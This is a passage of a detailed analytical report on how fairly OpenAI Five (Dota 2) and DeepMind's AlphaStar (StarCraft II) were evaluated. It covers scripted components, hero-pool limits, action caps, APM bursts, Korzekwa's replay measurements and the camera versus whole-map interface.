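OG tried to draft against the agent's supposed weaknesses, which WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* identified as early ambushes and trouble with randomness. In the first game, OG's picks included Riki, a hero that can become invisible. The draft program estimated that OG's first pick raised the agent's chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%, and that the next two raised it further. It rated the Riki pick as optimal, but Berner and colleagues add that people play Riki very differently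 from the agent.

In the first game, OG killed several of the agent's heroes about five minutes in, and the agent's estimate of its chance of winning dropped. At around 18 minutes, the agent killed three of OG's heroes in a row, and its estimate reached 95%. The agent won that game after 38 minutes and the second after 21.

Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, one of OG's players, told an interviewer afterwards that OG would surely win at least one of five more games and would be winning very reliably after 50. He thought the agent had exploitable flaws in how it handled map vision. OG did not get to play those games, but thousands of other teams soon had a chance to look for flaws.

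### The public games and the team that won ten

OpenAI opened the agent to the public from 18 to 21 April. It played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, some right after an unfavourable draft. Without the abandoned games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reported that 459 games passed before anyone beat the bot. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to win. In all, 29 teams won 42 games. Anyone could enter, so the bot's win rate is not a win rate against professionals. One team's ten consecutive wins are better evidence of whether the bot had weaknesses that people could find and reuse.

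ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes that team's method. Its players spread out along the map's three main paths and avoided large fights, which were the agent's strength. They killed the agent's computer-controlled soldiers before the soldiers reached the team's base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy soldiers are nearby. They used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack buildings and get away. They also bought items suited to destroying buildings. Once the agent's ancient was exposed, the agent was slow to defend it.

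One team used this method to get almost a quarter of all the human wins. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reported that OpenAI had switched off the agent's learning for the event, so the agent could not adapt as people repeated the method. Brockman said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-programmed bots. The results are consistent with that, since the method took coordination and few teams won even twice in a row. But the agent could lose repeatedly to a plan it had not learned to counter.

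### What OpenAI scripted

After the public games, Brockman wrote that scripted components were "a clear weakness that won't change with training". Four remained in the final system:

- **Abilities.** A hero becomes stronger by improving its spells, and the agent improved them in a fixed order.
- **Purchases.** A simple rule kept each hero supplied with consumable items such as healing, and stopped buying them after a certain time. Other items followed a fixed list for each hero.
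- **Inventory.** A hero can use six items and carry up to three more in reserve. A script kept roughly the most valuable six in use.
- **Courier.** A set of hand-written rules steered it.

Until December 2018, OpenAI also scripted buyback, which lets a player spend gold to revive a dead hero at once. When the engineers first let the network control buyback, it used it badly and began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which every player misused it. The engineers then gave the network control in only some training games and increased that share over time.

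Scripted item purchases matter most against an unusual opponent. A human team that keeps losing buildings to invisible heroes can spend more on items that reveal them, but OpenAI Five's network could not change what it bought. Brockman still considered invisibility something the agent could learn, and better positioning might have helped without new items. Berner and colleagues believed that an agent without these scripts could ultimately play better, but they kept them because they considered the agent already superhuman.

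Unlike the restricted hero pool, the scripts limited only the agent. People could still buy and use whatever the rules allowed. The scripts probably weakened the agent against good opponents, although they also spared it from learning to make some decisions that every human player faces.

### Would more heroes have needed only 20% more training?

Berner and colleagues tested how hero pool size affected learning speed. They trained separate agents with different pools, including 5, 17 and 80 heroes. In each training game, both teams received five heroes at random from the pool. The researchers then compared the agents in evaluation games that used only the smallest set of five heroes.

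They measured learning speed by counting how many successive versions of its network an agent needed to reach a given skill rating:

speed-up = versions needed by the baseline ÷ versions needed by the agent under test

The 80-hero agent trained at about 0.8 times the speed of the 17-hero agent. Berner and colleagues described this as 20% slower and hypothesised that an agent with the larger pool could reach a similarly high level with about 20% more training time. Their formula gives 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many versions, so 25% would be closer, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

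The experiment shows that learning carried over between heroes. A given hero appears on a given team in 29% of training games with a pool of 17 heroes, but in only about 6% with a pool of 80. The 80-hero agent therefore had far less practice with each of the five test heroes, yet it learned to play them almost as quickly. Much of what it learned with other heroes, such as when to fight or retreat, must have been useful for these five as well.

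But the evaluation did not test the other 75 heroes. An agent could play the five test heroes well and still misuse one whose spells work unusually. The experiment also covered only the early stages of training, and Berner and colleagues warned that the slowdown might grow later. Small mistakes with a hero matter more at the professional level than among weak players. The pool of 80 also left out 37 of the game's 117 heroes.

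OpenAI had less success enlarging the hero pool of its main agent. After The International, it spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. The new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of players and were still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match with OG. OpenAI had not found the cause, but suggested that the network might be too small, that training might need better-matched opponents, or that the new heroes might need more time to catch up. The final pool was smaller than in August because OpenAI dropped Lich after Valve changed the hero's abilities.

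The two results are compatible because the experiment's agents trained with all their heroes from the start, whereas the main agent had to learn new heroes while its opponents played familiar ones expertly. Training a new agent from scratch with a large pool might have avoided that problem. Berner and colleagues did train a second agent from scratch, which beat the original in over 98% of games, but they used the final 17-hero environment. They never trained an agent with a larger pool to professional level, so the 20% estimate remains an extrapolation.

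### Superhuman at a smaller game

Berner and colleagues concluded that OpenAI Five showed "superhuman performance on a difficult task". Their abstract does not mention the restrictions, though the paper lists them when it introduces the game. DeepMind claimed that AlphaStar played StarCraft II without such simplifications.

By April 2019, the evidence of the agent's skill was much stronger than in August 2018. The unfamiliar courier rule was gone, and wards, Roshan and most items were back. The agent had beaten four professional teams in a row, with line-ups chosen in several ways. Every hero in the pool came from the regular game, so human players could use most of what they already knew. Even with only 17 heroes, the game required plenty of difficult planning, so the wins were meaningful despite the remaining restrictions.

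The smaller pool nevertheless kept professionals from using some of their skill. They know how more than 100 heroes combine, and in the regular game they could have looked for a combination that exploited the agent's habits. The missing items may also have mattered, because players of the full game often use illusions and summoned creatures to attack buildings while their heroes stay out of danger. This resembles the plan that won ten games in a row, so allowing the items might have made the agent's known weakness worse. OpenAI Five could perhaps have learned to defend against them, but nobody tested that.

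Irpan found the limited pool "a bit disappointing", partly because it restricted what people could learn from the agent. The agent could not discover anything about heroes it never played, and a strategy that worked among 17 heroes might fail when opponents could choose from all of them. He still considered the win impressive. The evidence supports calling the agent superhuman at the 17-hero game against teams that had little chance to study it. It lost repeatedly to one team that found a strategy that worked against it, and OpenAI never entered it in a match with the full hero pool.

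## Did AlphaStar beat TLO and MaNa by clicking faster than people can?

DeepMind removed no units or buildings from StarCraft II for AlphaStar, but the agent's ten wins in December 2018 all came in Protoss-against-Protoss games on one map, Catalyst LE. DeepMind had trained the agent on a single race to save time and get less variable results. The Escapist disputed the company's claim that the matches took place "without any game restrictions", since the three races make six possible pairings and AlphaStar could play only as Protoss.

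This restriction mattered most for Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who specialised in Zerg. DeepMind rated his Protoss at Grandmaster level, the league for the top 200 players in each region. He lost all five games on 12 December. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, whom DeepMind placed among the ten strongest Protoss players, also lost all five games on 19 December, after the agents had trained for another week. MaNa's games are the better test, and most of the argument about speed concerns them.

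Neither player could study his opponent beforehand, and DeepMind used a different agent in every game. In a public question session the day after the January announcement, MaNa said his lack of information had been AlphaStar's biggest advantage. When he saw it put up several buildings that produce basic soldiers, he feared he would lose within a minute, so he defended too heavily and neglected his economy. Some of AlphaStar's success may therefore have come from surprise rather than speed.

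### Stalkers against Immortals

Viewers complained most about the fourth game against MaNa. AlphaStar had built a large army of Stalkers, ranged units that can "blink", or teleport a short distance. MaNa had Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers. AlphaStar split its Stalkers into three groups that repeatedly attacked from different sides and pulled back until MaNa had no Immortals left. Irpan (2019) wrote that viewers saw AlphaStar reach 900 and even 1,500 APM (25 actions per second), far above what anyone had seen from a person.

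To save one damaged Stalker, a person has to notice it, click on it in a moving crowd, press the key for blink and click on a safe spot. AlphaStar specified the unit and destination directly and did not have to move a camera between the three groups. In the question session, one viewer suggested that MaNa could probably blink whole groups of Stalkers just as quickly, but could never pick individual groups out of a large clump so precisely.

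MaNa largely agreed with the critics. He said AlphaStar won whenever the two armies were similar in size, and that its unit control was clearly the best part of its play. When asked whether decisions or mechanics had won the games, he said mechanics, because the games had involved few crucial decisions.

### What the action cap allowed

Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, gave the exact limits in the same question session. DeepMind had consulted TLO and Blizzard and taken the values from human statistics. The system ignored any actions the agent issued beyond a limit.

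| Window | Highest average rate | Most actions in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 APM | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 APM | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 APM | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 APM | 300 |

The last column is the rate divided by 60 and multiplied by the length of the window in seconds. For the 5-second window, 600 ÷ 60 × 5 = 50.

None of these limits controlled how the agent spread its actions within five seconds. It could issue all 50 allowed actions in one second, a rate of 3,000 APM, and still average 600 APM over the five seconds if it did nothing for the other four. It could also fight at a steady 600 APM for ten seconds, which would use up its 15-second allowance.

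AlphaStar probably could not issue 50 actions in a second in practice. David Silver, another of the project's leaders, said the network took about 50 milliseconds to compute an action. If it computed one action at a time, it could produce at most about 20 a second, or 1,200 APM, which is still twice the professional player Serral's rate in the ten-second stretch described earlier.

AlphaStar could reach the viewers' figure of 1,500 APM without breaking its cap, because the two numbers counted different things. Vinyals explained that the cap applied to the agent's own commands, not to the total on Blizzard's counter. The counter could record up to three actions per command, so 50 commands in five seconds could appear on screen as 150 actions, a rate of 1,800 APM.

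This difference may have made the cap much looser than it looked. Vinyals said that a game lasted about ten minutes on average and took the agent about 1,000 actions, or 100 a minute. DeepMind's published average for the matches was 277 APM. Vinyals's figures are round numbers and the ten minutes refers to training games, but the comparison suggests that the game's counter recorded one command as nearly three actions. A person has to select a unit, choose an ability and click on a target in separate steps. If DeepMind's human statistics came from the game's counter, a cap of 600 commands a minute let AlphaStar do up to three times as much as a person at 600 APM.

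The agent's reaction time was less of a problem. DeepMind reported an average delay of 350 milliseconds between observation and action. The final version of OpenAI Five averaged 217. Silver said that AlphaStar observed the game every 250 milliseconds on average, and that computing an action and communicating with the game took another 100. Some viewers thought it looked like a strong player with a slow connection, because it sometimes failed to pull a unit out of danger when there was time. But the network set the time between observations, so it could wait less than average during a fight. The delay also did not limit how many commands it could issue once it had started to respond.

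### The chart that made AlphaStar look slow

DeepMind's announcement charted the distribution of the three players' speeds over the matches. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), MaNa 390 and TLO 678. Team Liquid's news site repeated these averages in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* and said that the limits on the agent's speed kept it in line with human professionals.

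TLO's average of 678 APM overstates how fast he played. It works out to more than 11 actions a second for a whole match, which is faster than the highest five-second rate that Korzekwa found for MaNa in his second game against AlphaStar. TLO used rapid-fire hotkeys, which repeat a command for as long as the player holds the key. He also used a key binding that moves units between control groups, the sets of units that a player can select with one key. Irpan wrote that TLO's bindings produced many "phantom actions" that did nothing, and considered MaNa's numbers a better guide to professional speed.

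On 29 January 2019, five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a clarification to the chart's caption. In it, DeepMind explained TLO's key bindings and acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM (EPM) were sometimes higher than both players', meaning that it sometimes performed more useful actions in a few seconds than either professional. DeepMind did not include how often this happened or how large the difference was.

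With TLO excluded, the chart supported the critics. Irpan pointed out that AlphaStar's average speed was lower than MaNa's, but its distribution had a longer tail, meaning that it spent more time at very high speeds. AlphaStar acted slowly while building its economy, when people often click just to keep busy, and those slow periods offset its bursts in battle when its speed was averaged.

Some readers thought DeepMind had meant to mislead them. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Did AlphaStar just click faster* saw the chart as strong evidence of "malicious misrepresentation or willful ignorance" by at least a small part of the team. DeepMind released replays of all the matches and gave the exact cap within a day, which counts against malice. But its clarification didn't change the announcement's conclusion, which attributed the wins to better decisions "rather than superior click-rate,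 faster reaction times, or the raw interface".

DeepMind's evidence did not support the part of its conclusion about click rate. DeepMind drew that conclusion after an experiment in which an agent that had to use a camera became almost as strong as one that could see the whole map. The result is evidence of how much seeing the whole map helped, but DeepMind did not report varying the action cap. Its only other evidence on speed was the averages.

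### What Korzekwa found in the replays

Korzekwa wanted to learn how fast people act during fights. He asked users of Reddit's StarCraft forum which professionals were exceptionally fast, then found 51 replays of tournament matches with at least one of them. He excluded files that were too old to open and most matches that repeated a player, map or pairing of races, and stopped at 15 replays, when he thought he had enough data.

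He used a program called Scelight to divide each match into five-second intervals and recorded each player's three fastest. He then watched the replay to judge whether the player was mainly fighting in each, and measured two to four more five-second stretches of combat per player. He also took about ten measurements from each of MaNa's five December games against AlphaStar.

The second of those games shows why he treated combat separately. MaNa was faster than AlphaStar both on average over the match (270 APM to 180) and in his fastest five seconds (615 APM to 495). But MaNa's peak came from the idle switching between groups described earlier, while AlphaStar's came in the fight that probably won it the game. In that fight, AlphaStar moved its army into MaNa's base in a tight group, concentrated its fire on his most vulnerable units, and lifted others off the ground to disable them. It also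 issued a few commands to keep its own base producing.

The table converts Korzekwa's main results into the number of actions in five seconds.

| Measurement | APM | Actions in 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, common peaks outside combat | 550–600 | 46–50 |
| Professionals, most peaks in combat | 200–350 | 17–29 |
| Lowest combat peak of a winning professional | 215 | 18 |
| MaNa's peak in game 2, outside combat | 615 | 51 |
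| AlphaStar's peak in game 2, in combat | 495 | 41 |

A few professionals had combat peaks well above 350 APM. Korzekwa found that these peaks always included needless clicks or orders to produce new units, which made it hard to tell how much of the speed went into fighting. He could not say with confidence that anyone exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat without such actions.

In its games against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and more than 500 APM for longer than five seconds on six. Korzekwa saw no needless clicking or inaccurate commands in these bursts. In every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, its APM peaked at almost 500 or higher, more than twice the 215 with which one professional had won a tournament match.

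He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have "substantially influenced the match", and that AlphaStar probably won through speed. He also thought the question was harder to settle than many of DeepMind's critics made it seem. He had expected the comparison to be easy, because a replay is just a list of commands.

Korzekwa listed five possible sources of error:

- The fastest players may not have been in his sample, since he relied on suggestions from a small number of Reddit users and friends.
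- He judged by eye whether a player was fighting, and he was not an expert on the game.
- Scelight seemed to place events a few seconds away from where they happened, which matters when a bin lasts only five seconds.
- The five-second length was somewhat arbitrary, though others in the StarCraft community used it too.
- Scelight left out some actions, such as camera movements, and he had not checked its code for others.

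The timing error could have greatly affected individual measurements, because a fight can begin or end within five seconds. It is less likely to explain the whole difference between the two groups, unless it consistently made people look slower in combat and AlphaStar look faster. The choice of players probably made the human group look faster, since Korzekwa was looking for exceptionally fast professionals.

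The sample had another weakness that he did not list. It covered several pairings of races, while AlphaStar's games were all Protoss against Protoss. Some armies need more individual attention than others, so a comparison with fast Protoss players using many Stalkers would have been more informative. The count also leaves out camera movements, which makes people look slower than they are. Moving the view during a battle takes a professional time and dexterity, and AlphaStar did not have to do it.

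Korzekwa also surveyed opinions in January and February 2019, before he began the replay study. He received 20 usable answers from friends, colleagues and members of an effective altruism group on Facebook, who rated their own StarCraft II expertise at 4.6 out of 10 on average. All of them thought that AlphaStar's control of units in combat was important to the result, and they rated its peak APM and its camera as the two most important of 12 factors. These answers are the opinions of a small group of interested people, not independent evidence about why AlphaStar won.

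### Pietikäinen's argument about speed and precision

Aleksi Pietikäinen made the best-known case against DeepMind soon after the broadcast. According to Boing Boing, he argued that AlphaStar played with superhuman speed and precision, and that DeepMind had failed to restrict it to what a person could physically do and probably knew this. He called it "deeply unsatisfying" that members of the project claimed the agent had human-like limits when it was winning through superhuman execution. He also theorized that DeepMind had left the cap so loose because the agent imitated human clicking.

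*Did AlphaStar just click faster* summarises his figures, in which AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 actions per minute for five seconds at a time and 1,500 for fractions of a second, while the fastest human player could not stay above 500 for more than a second or two.

Korzekwa's data contradicts the last claim if it refers to ordinary APM. He found that very fast players can exceed 600 APM for five seconds, and that Serral kept up that rate for ten. The claim is more plausible for precise, useful actions in combat, where Korzekwa could not confirm any human rate above 450 APM. Pietikäinen's figures for AlphaStar are much higher than the 495 APM peak Korzekwa measured in the second game, perhaps because the two analyses used different games or counters. In both, AlphaStar's bursts in combat were faster than any attributed to a person.

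Precision may have mattered as much as the number of actions. People miss more often when they click faster, but AlphaStar's commands were exact at any speed. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that in most fights, with six to ten units, AlphaStar acted about as fast as its opponent and had an advantage because "its clicks are just better". If so, a stricter action cap would have removed only part of the advantage.

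Vinyals responded to the complaints by saying that many of AlphaStar's actions were wasted. The agent had learned from human replays, and it often repeated movement orders that its units were already following, so its effective actions per minute (EPM) were lower than its total actions per minute (APM). This is a fair objection to the on-screen figures, but it does not explain the bursts, because DeepMind's clarification of 29 January referred specifically to effective actions, and Korzekwa found no repeated orders of this kind in the combat peaks he examined.

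### Good decisions with fast hands

An administrator of a league for StarCraft II bots wrote after the matches that some of the league's bots reached 70,000 actions per minute or more and still lost to opponents that made better decisions. He considered the hard part of micro to be deciding when to fight or retreat, which enemy to attack first and from which direction to approach. He said nobody had solved these problems in the ten years since bots began playing the original StarCraft.

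Irpan also thought that critics were too quick to separate micro from intelligence. He was impressed by how well AlphaStar chose when to advance or withdraw its Stalkers, which depended on the position and make-up of both armies and on a guess about where the rest of MaNa's army was. In the fourth game, speed let AlphaStar carry out three hit-and-run attacks at once, but without good timing it would have lost Stalkers in all three places.

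Some of AlphaStar's choices did not depend on speed. It kept building workers well past the point where professionals usually stop. Team Liquid's report listed this among decisions that professionals would question, but Irpan considered it reasonable because the extra workers replace those lost in raids. MaNa copied it in his live game on 24 January and thought it had worked well. TLO said the agent had shown him strategies he had not thought of.

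AlphaStar's preference for Stalkers is harder to interpret, because its strategy and its speed were not separate causes of its success. A person would be making a mistake by building Stalkers against Immortals, since they could not control the Stalkers well enough to win. AlphaStar had learned in training that such armies won, so building them was a good decision. Like human players, it chose a strategy that suited its abilities.

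DeepMind's defenders could reasonably call this use of speed a legitimate discovery, because the agent won within limits that DeepMind had set in consultation with a professional. The agent also had to ration its actions, and Korzekwa noticed that it seemed to save a large share of them for critical moments. In the question session, TLO agreed that the bursts might be a problem, but noted that an agent that uses its actions on one fight could leave itself vulnerable elsewhere.

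That vulnerability may have been small in practice. If the agent destroys most of the opponent's army with 50 actions in a few seconds, the opponent has little left to attack with while the agent waits for its allowance to recover. There is strong evidence that the agent's speed helped it win, whether or not it exploited a gap in its rules.

Irpan thought people were angry mainly because of what DeepMind had led them to expect. Viewers had heard that AlphaStar's speed was within human limits and assumed that it would play like a very good professional. Its Stalkers then made moves that no professional could. Irpan called this a broken "implied contract", and guessed that nobody would have minded if AlphaStar had openly used thousands of APM throughout. He saw the same reaction to OpenAI Five. A human player chose Axe, a hero that attacks by teleporting next to its enemies, and the agent disabled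 Axe every time, the moment it arrived. Reaction time was among the first things the audience asked about.

In *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, Young likewise objected to DeepMind's claims that the agent played under human-like restrictions, but had no real objection to the agent itself or even to conditions that favoured it.

### How much of the result was speed?

DeepMind had no accepted human limit to apply, and Korzekwa's results could support several. A cap based on the highest human rate of any kind would allow more than 600 APM over five seconds, while one based on the highest credible rate in combat would allow about 450. Korzekwa suggested looking for the lowest peak APM with which a player can still win at the top level, because nobody could then say that the agent needed more speed than a person. In his sample that was 215 APM, though he might have missed a faster moment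 in the same match. He expected some uncertainty to remain even if he spent months studying the game and writing better software.

Korzekwa's measurements, DeepMind's clarification and MaNa's own account are good evidence that AlphaStar had a superhuman advantage in combat in its games against MaNa. They don't show that AlphaStar would have lost without that advantage. AlphaStar had a fast burst of actions in each of its five wins against MaNa, so there is no slower win for comparison. MaNa's unfamiliarity with the agents and AlphaStar's view of the whole map also affected those games.

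Much less is known about the games against TLO. Korzekwa did not include them in his combat measurements, and TLO's key bindings make his APM useless for comparison. The agents that beat TLO were weaker than the ones that beat MaNa, and lost 94% of their training games against them. TLO played his second-best race against an opponent he knew nothing about, which may be enough to explain some of his five losses.

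Training agents under different caps would have been a better test than any study of the replays. Vinyals said that DeepMind had trained some early agents with very low APM limits and that they "did not micro at all", but he gave no results for how well they played. Irpan proposed limiting actions per second to see whether AlphaStar would have to learn new strategies. A LessWrong commenter suggested slowing the game to a tenth of its normal speed, so that a person would have time to control each unit separately. DeepMind chose to limit actions, and Scientific American reported that it restricted the agent further before its next public games.

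## How much did AlphaStar gain from seeing the whole map?

The agents that beat TLO and MaNa in December 2018 had no camera, so each observation included full details of every unit on the map that wasn't hidden by the fog of war. DeepMind compared this to playing with "a zoomed out view of the game".

David Choi, who helped design AlphaStar's interface at DeepMind, treated attention as part of the game in his 2020 master's thesis. He warned that a game can lose what made it interesting to researchers if a program interacts with it differently from people, just as chess becomes a much simpler search problem without a time limit.

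### Paying for information

A person has to move the camera to see how a battle across the map is going, and has to select some units to read their details. Korzekwa pointed out that AlphaStar had to do neither. Its action cap was therefore looser than it looked, because the agent could use all its actions to give orders, while a person working at the same speed used some of theirs to find out which orders to give.

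The difference is largest when a player is fighting in several places. Suppose a player wants to pull one badly damaged unit out of each of three battles. A person has to move the camera to each battle in turn, find the unit, click on it and send it away. The last unit may die before the player gets there, and the player cannot tell beforehand which battle is the most urgent. AlphaStar could compare the health of every unit in all three battles from one observation and start with the unit closest to death.

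DeepMind's researchers said that seeing the whole map gave AlphaStar no real advantage because it concentrated on one area at a time, according to the news report *Google deepmind ai starcraft 2 victory*. In DeepMind's analysis of the games, AlphaStar "switched context" about 30 times a minute, roughly as often as MaNa or TLO, which suggested that it had an implicit focus of attention. The match commentators, however, thought no person could have controlled units in three areas at once as AlphaStar did.

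The rate of thirty switches a minute, or one every two seconds, shows how often AlphaStar moved between areas, but not how it decided when to move. A person often has to look at another area to learn whether it needs attention, whereas AlphaStar already had that information. The figure is also an average over whole games, so the rate might have been different during the fights that decided them.

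Korzekwa thought the whole-map view was probably a significant advantage, and that AlphaStar used it "to great effect" to control units across the map in its five wins against MaNa. But AlphaStar also acted in very fast bursts in those games, so it is impossible to tell from the replays alone how much the view helped and how much the speed did.

### MaNa's win on 24 January 2019

By the time DeepMind announced the December results, it had trained a version of AlphaStar with a camera. This agent chose when and where to move its view, received only on-screen information, and could direct its actions only at locations within the view. MaNa played it live during the announcement broadcast (Synced, 2019).

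AlphaStar started the game better but then made blunders that MaNa exploited, according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss players*. While AlphaStar's large army of Stalkers was away from its base, MaNa dropped Immortals there from a Warp Prism, a flying transport. When the army returned to defend, he picked up the Immortals and flew them out of reach, and when the Stalkers left again, he came back. AlphaStar kept responding in the same way.

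Stalkers can shoot flying units, so AlphaStar could have left a few at home and attacked with the rest. Instead, it marched back and forth, which gave MaNa time to build more Immortals, and he used them to win the game. Korzekwa called AlphaStar's response a "blatant failure" to manage its units sensibly.

The raids alone may not have decided the game. According to a commenter under Team Liquid's report, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, MaNa said the Immortal drop did not win it for him. This is second-hand, but MaNa had also scouted carefully and built the kind of army that normally beats Stalkers.

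### Was the camera to blame?

Korzekwa considered three explanations for the loss: the agent could not cope with the camera, it had not trained long enough, or AlphaStar had always had flaws that people could exploit and MaNa had found one. He suspected the first two mattered most.

The camera explanation fits how the agent played. Korzekwa noticed that it seemed worse than the December agents at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to split its army. It had to use actions to look around and remember what was happening off screen. Moving its army together meant it didn't have to keep switching its view between one group defending its base and another attacking.

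AlphaStar noticed the raids, since it kept sending its army back to stop them. Its mistake was sending so many units and continuing to do so after this had failed. An agent that could see the whole map might have made the same mistake. The camera could still have contributed indirectly, if AlphaStar had learned to keep its army together because separate groups were hard to manage through a small view.

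The January agent had trained for seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. Korzekwa compared it with the agents that faced TLO, which had about the same amount of training and lost 94% of their internal games against the agents that later beat MaNa. If another week of training made that much difference, the January agent could have been much weaker than MaNa's December opponents even without the camera restriction.

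However, the 94% figure is for the agents that faced TLO. DeepMind trained the January agent against the existing league, so it could practise against strong opponents that did not exist when the league began. Seven days of that training may have improved an agent more than the league's first seven days did.

DeepMind trained two new agents against the league, one with a camera and one that saw the whole map. It reported that the camera agent was "almost as strong" as the other, with a match-making rating (MMR) above 7,000 on its internal leaderboard. The accompanying chart follows both agents over the same seven days, so the comparison controlled for training time and is better evidence about the camera than the result of the live match.

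But those ratings came from games against other AlphaStar agents. In DeepMind's chart, both new agents finished well above its estimate of MaNa's level, yet MaNa won. An agent can earn a high internal rating despite a serious weakness if none of its usual opponents exploit it. Korzekwa similarly pointed out that agents learn to defend against tactics they meet in training, and that nobody outside DeepMind knew whether any member of the league had used such raids.

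Some evidence suggests that the December agents had serious weaknesses too. Another commenter under Team Liquid's report described "hilarious total failures" in both the fourth December game and the live match. The commenter said, for example, that AlphaStar attacked its own building and failed to replace a destroyed factory it needed to make units that detect invisible enemies. Korzekwa also found strange mistakes in replays from the summer of 2019, in which players believed they had met AlphaStar online. The agent trapped itself inside its own base with buildings and stuck to plans that were not working. These mistakes suggest that the January prototype was not the only version of AlphaStar that had difficulty changing a failing plan. But the later agents also had a camera, so their mistakes do not show that an agent with the whole-map view would have fallen for MaNa's raids.

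MaNa had also changed by the live match in January. He had played five games against AlphaStar in December and then had about five weeks to think about them. On the day of the live match, TLO defended him against people who thought he had played badly in December. In a tweet reproduced by Fortune (2019), TLO wrote that it was very difficult to face an opponent that played so differently from people without any previous experience of it.

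### Why one game cannot settle it

MaNa lost five games to AlphaStar and then won one, which could have happened even if nothing about the agents or MaNa had changed. In the rating model that Vinyals and colleagues used for their later online games, a player rated 568 points below an opponent has about a 16% chance of winning each game. Such a player would lose five games in a row about 40% of the time, and would still have a 16% chance of winning the sixth.

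The interface, the amount of training, the agent itself and MaNa's knowledge of his opponent all changed at once. Each change favoured MaNa, so each could explain his win, and we can't tell from the result which of them mattered, or by how much.

DeepMind could have run a better test, because it had also trained a new whole-map agent. MaNa could have played a series against each agent without knowing which one he was facing, and tried the same raid on both. If the whole-map agent had also marched its army back and forth, the camera could not have been the main cause. Testing a second pair of agents with 14 days of training would have shown whether the weakness disappeared with more training. Instead, DeepMind said it hoped to evaluate a fully trained camera agent soon, and the next public games used a revised camera rule.

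### The camera in the published version

In the version that Vinyals and colleagues described in *Nature* in October 2019, the agent's camera covers a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units (the map's units of distance), and moving the camera is one of the agent's actions. For an enemy unit that is outside the rectangle but not under fog, the agent receives only its owner, position and "display type". The display type distinguishes, for example, a building the agent can see now from one it saw before the fog returned, but it does not identify the kind of unit.

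This is close to what a person learns from the dots on the small overview map. Cloaked (invisible) enemy units appear in the agent's list only if they are inside the camera view. Even then, the agent does not receive most of the information about them unless it has a unit that can detect them.

| | December 2018 | 24 January 2019 | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | None | Agent moves it | Agent moves it |
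| Enemy units off screen | No screen limit; full data on every enemy outside the fog | No data on individual units, by DeepMind's description | Owner, position and display type |
| Where the agent can direct actions | Anywhere | Within the camera view | Locations anywhere; enemy units and some actions, such as placing buildings, only within the view |

The published camera rule was looser than DeepMind's description of the January one. AlphaStar could send units to an off-screen location without moving the camera there first. People can do this too by clicking on the overview map, but less accurately. Within the camera view, AlphaStar was less accurate than a person with a mouse, because it chose every location from a single grid of 256 by 256 points covering the whole map.

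AlphaStar kept other advantages. It could still follow the health and orders of its own units anywhere on the map, because the limits on off-screen information applied only to enemy units. It could also select any group of its own units, on or off screen. People can usually select off-screen units only if they have already assigned them to a control group, which is less flexible. Within its view, the agent also received details of units hidden behind others on the screen.

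Vinyals and colleagues wrote that the agent did not seem to exploit its more flexible selection and targeting, because it had learned from human games. They cited a statement by TLO, a consultant on the project and co-author of the paper. TLO thought the camera felt "very fair and more human-like", because the agent no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places. He had played both versions, so his account is useful evidence, but he did not discuss how the agent selected its units.

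Korzekwa's observations raise some doubt about the selection claim. In online replays from the summer of 2019, the suspected AlphaStar accounts used no control groups, and he had never known a high-level player to play without them. A person playing that way would have to bring units on screen and click on them or draw a box around them for every selection. The agent could specify units directly, so it did not need control groups. Their absence does not show how often it selected units outside the camera view, or whether doing so won it any games.

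### What the camera cost in DeepMind's test

Vinyals and colleagues also published an ablation of the camera that compared how often agents beat Elite, one of StarCraft II's built-in opponents. These agents had learned only by imitating human games, before any reinforcement learning. The ablation used only Protoss-against-Protoss games on one map, Kairos Junction.

| Interface | Win rate against the Elite bot |
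|---|---|
| With camera | 87% |
| Without camera | 96% |

The agent with a camera failed to win 13% of its games, more than three times the 4% for the agent without one. Under the paper's rating formula, these win rates imply a gap of about 250 Elo points. If the ratings held in games between the two agents, the agent without a camera would win almost three games in four. This estimate is rough because, in StarCraft, an agent that does better than another against a third opponent does not always beat that other agent.

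Vinyals and colleagues gave their imitation agent extra training on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. This also raised its Protoss-against-Protoss win rate against the Elite bot from 87% to 96%. Against this bot, removing the camera therefore helped an imitation agent about as much as extra training on winning games by some of the best players.

The effect on the December agents could have been larger or smaller. Through reinforcement learning, an agent with a camera might have learned to manage it well, which would reduce the disadvantage of having one. An agent without a camera might also have learned to fight on several fronts, a tactic rare in the human games it first imitated, which would increase the benefit of seeing the whole map. DeepMind's January comparison used agents trained by reinforcement learning and found only a small difference, but it tested them against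 other AlphaStar agents.

The Elite bot was also a weak opponent, which DeepMind placed at around Gold league, three leagues below Master. Neither experiment included a professional who would deliberately attack in two places to overload the agent's attention, the situation in which a camera limit should matter most.

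## How did DeepMind rewrite the limits, and how strong was AlphaStar under them?

Besides the new camera, DeepMind gave the version of AlphaStar published in October 2019 a much lower action cap. This version could execute at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five-second window, according to the *Nature* paper by Vinyals and colleagues, while the agents of December 2018 could issue 50 commands in the same time. A monitoring layer, software between the agent and the game, enforced the new limit.

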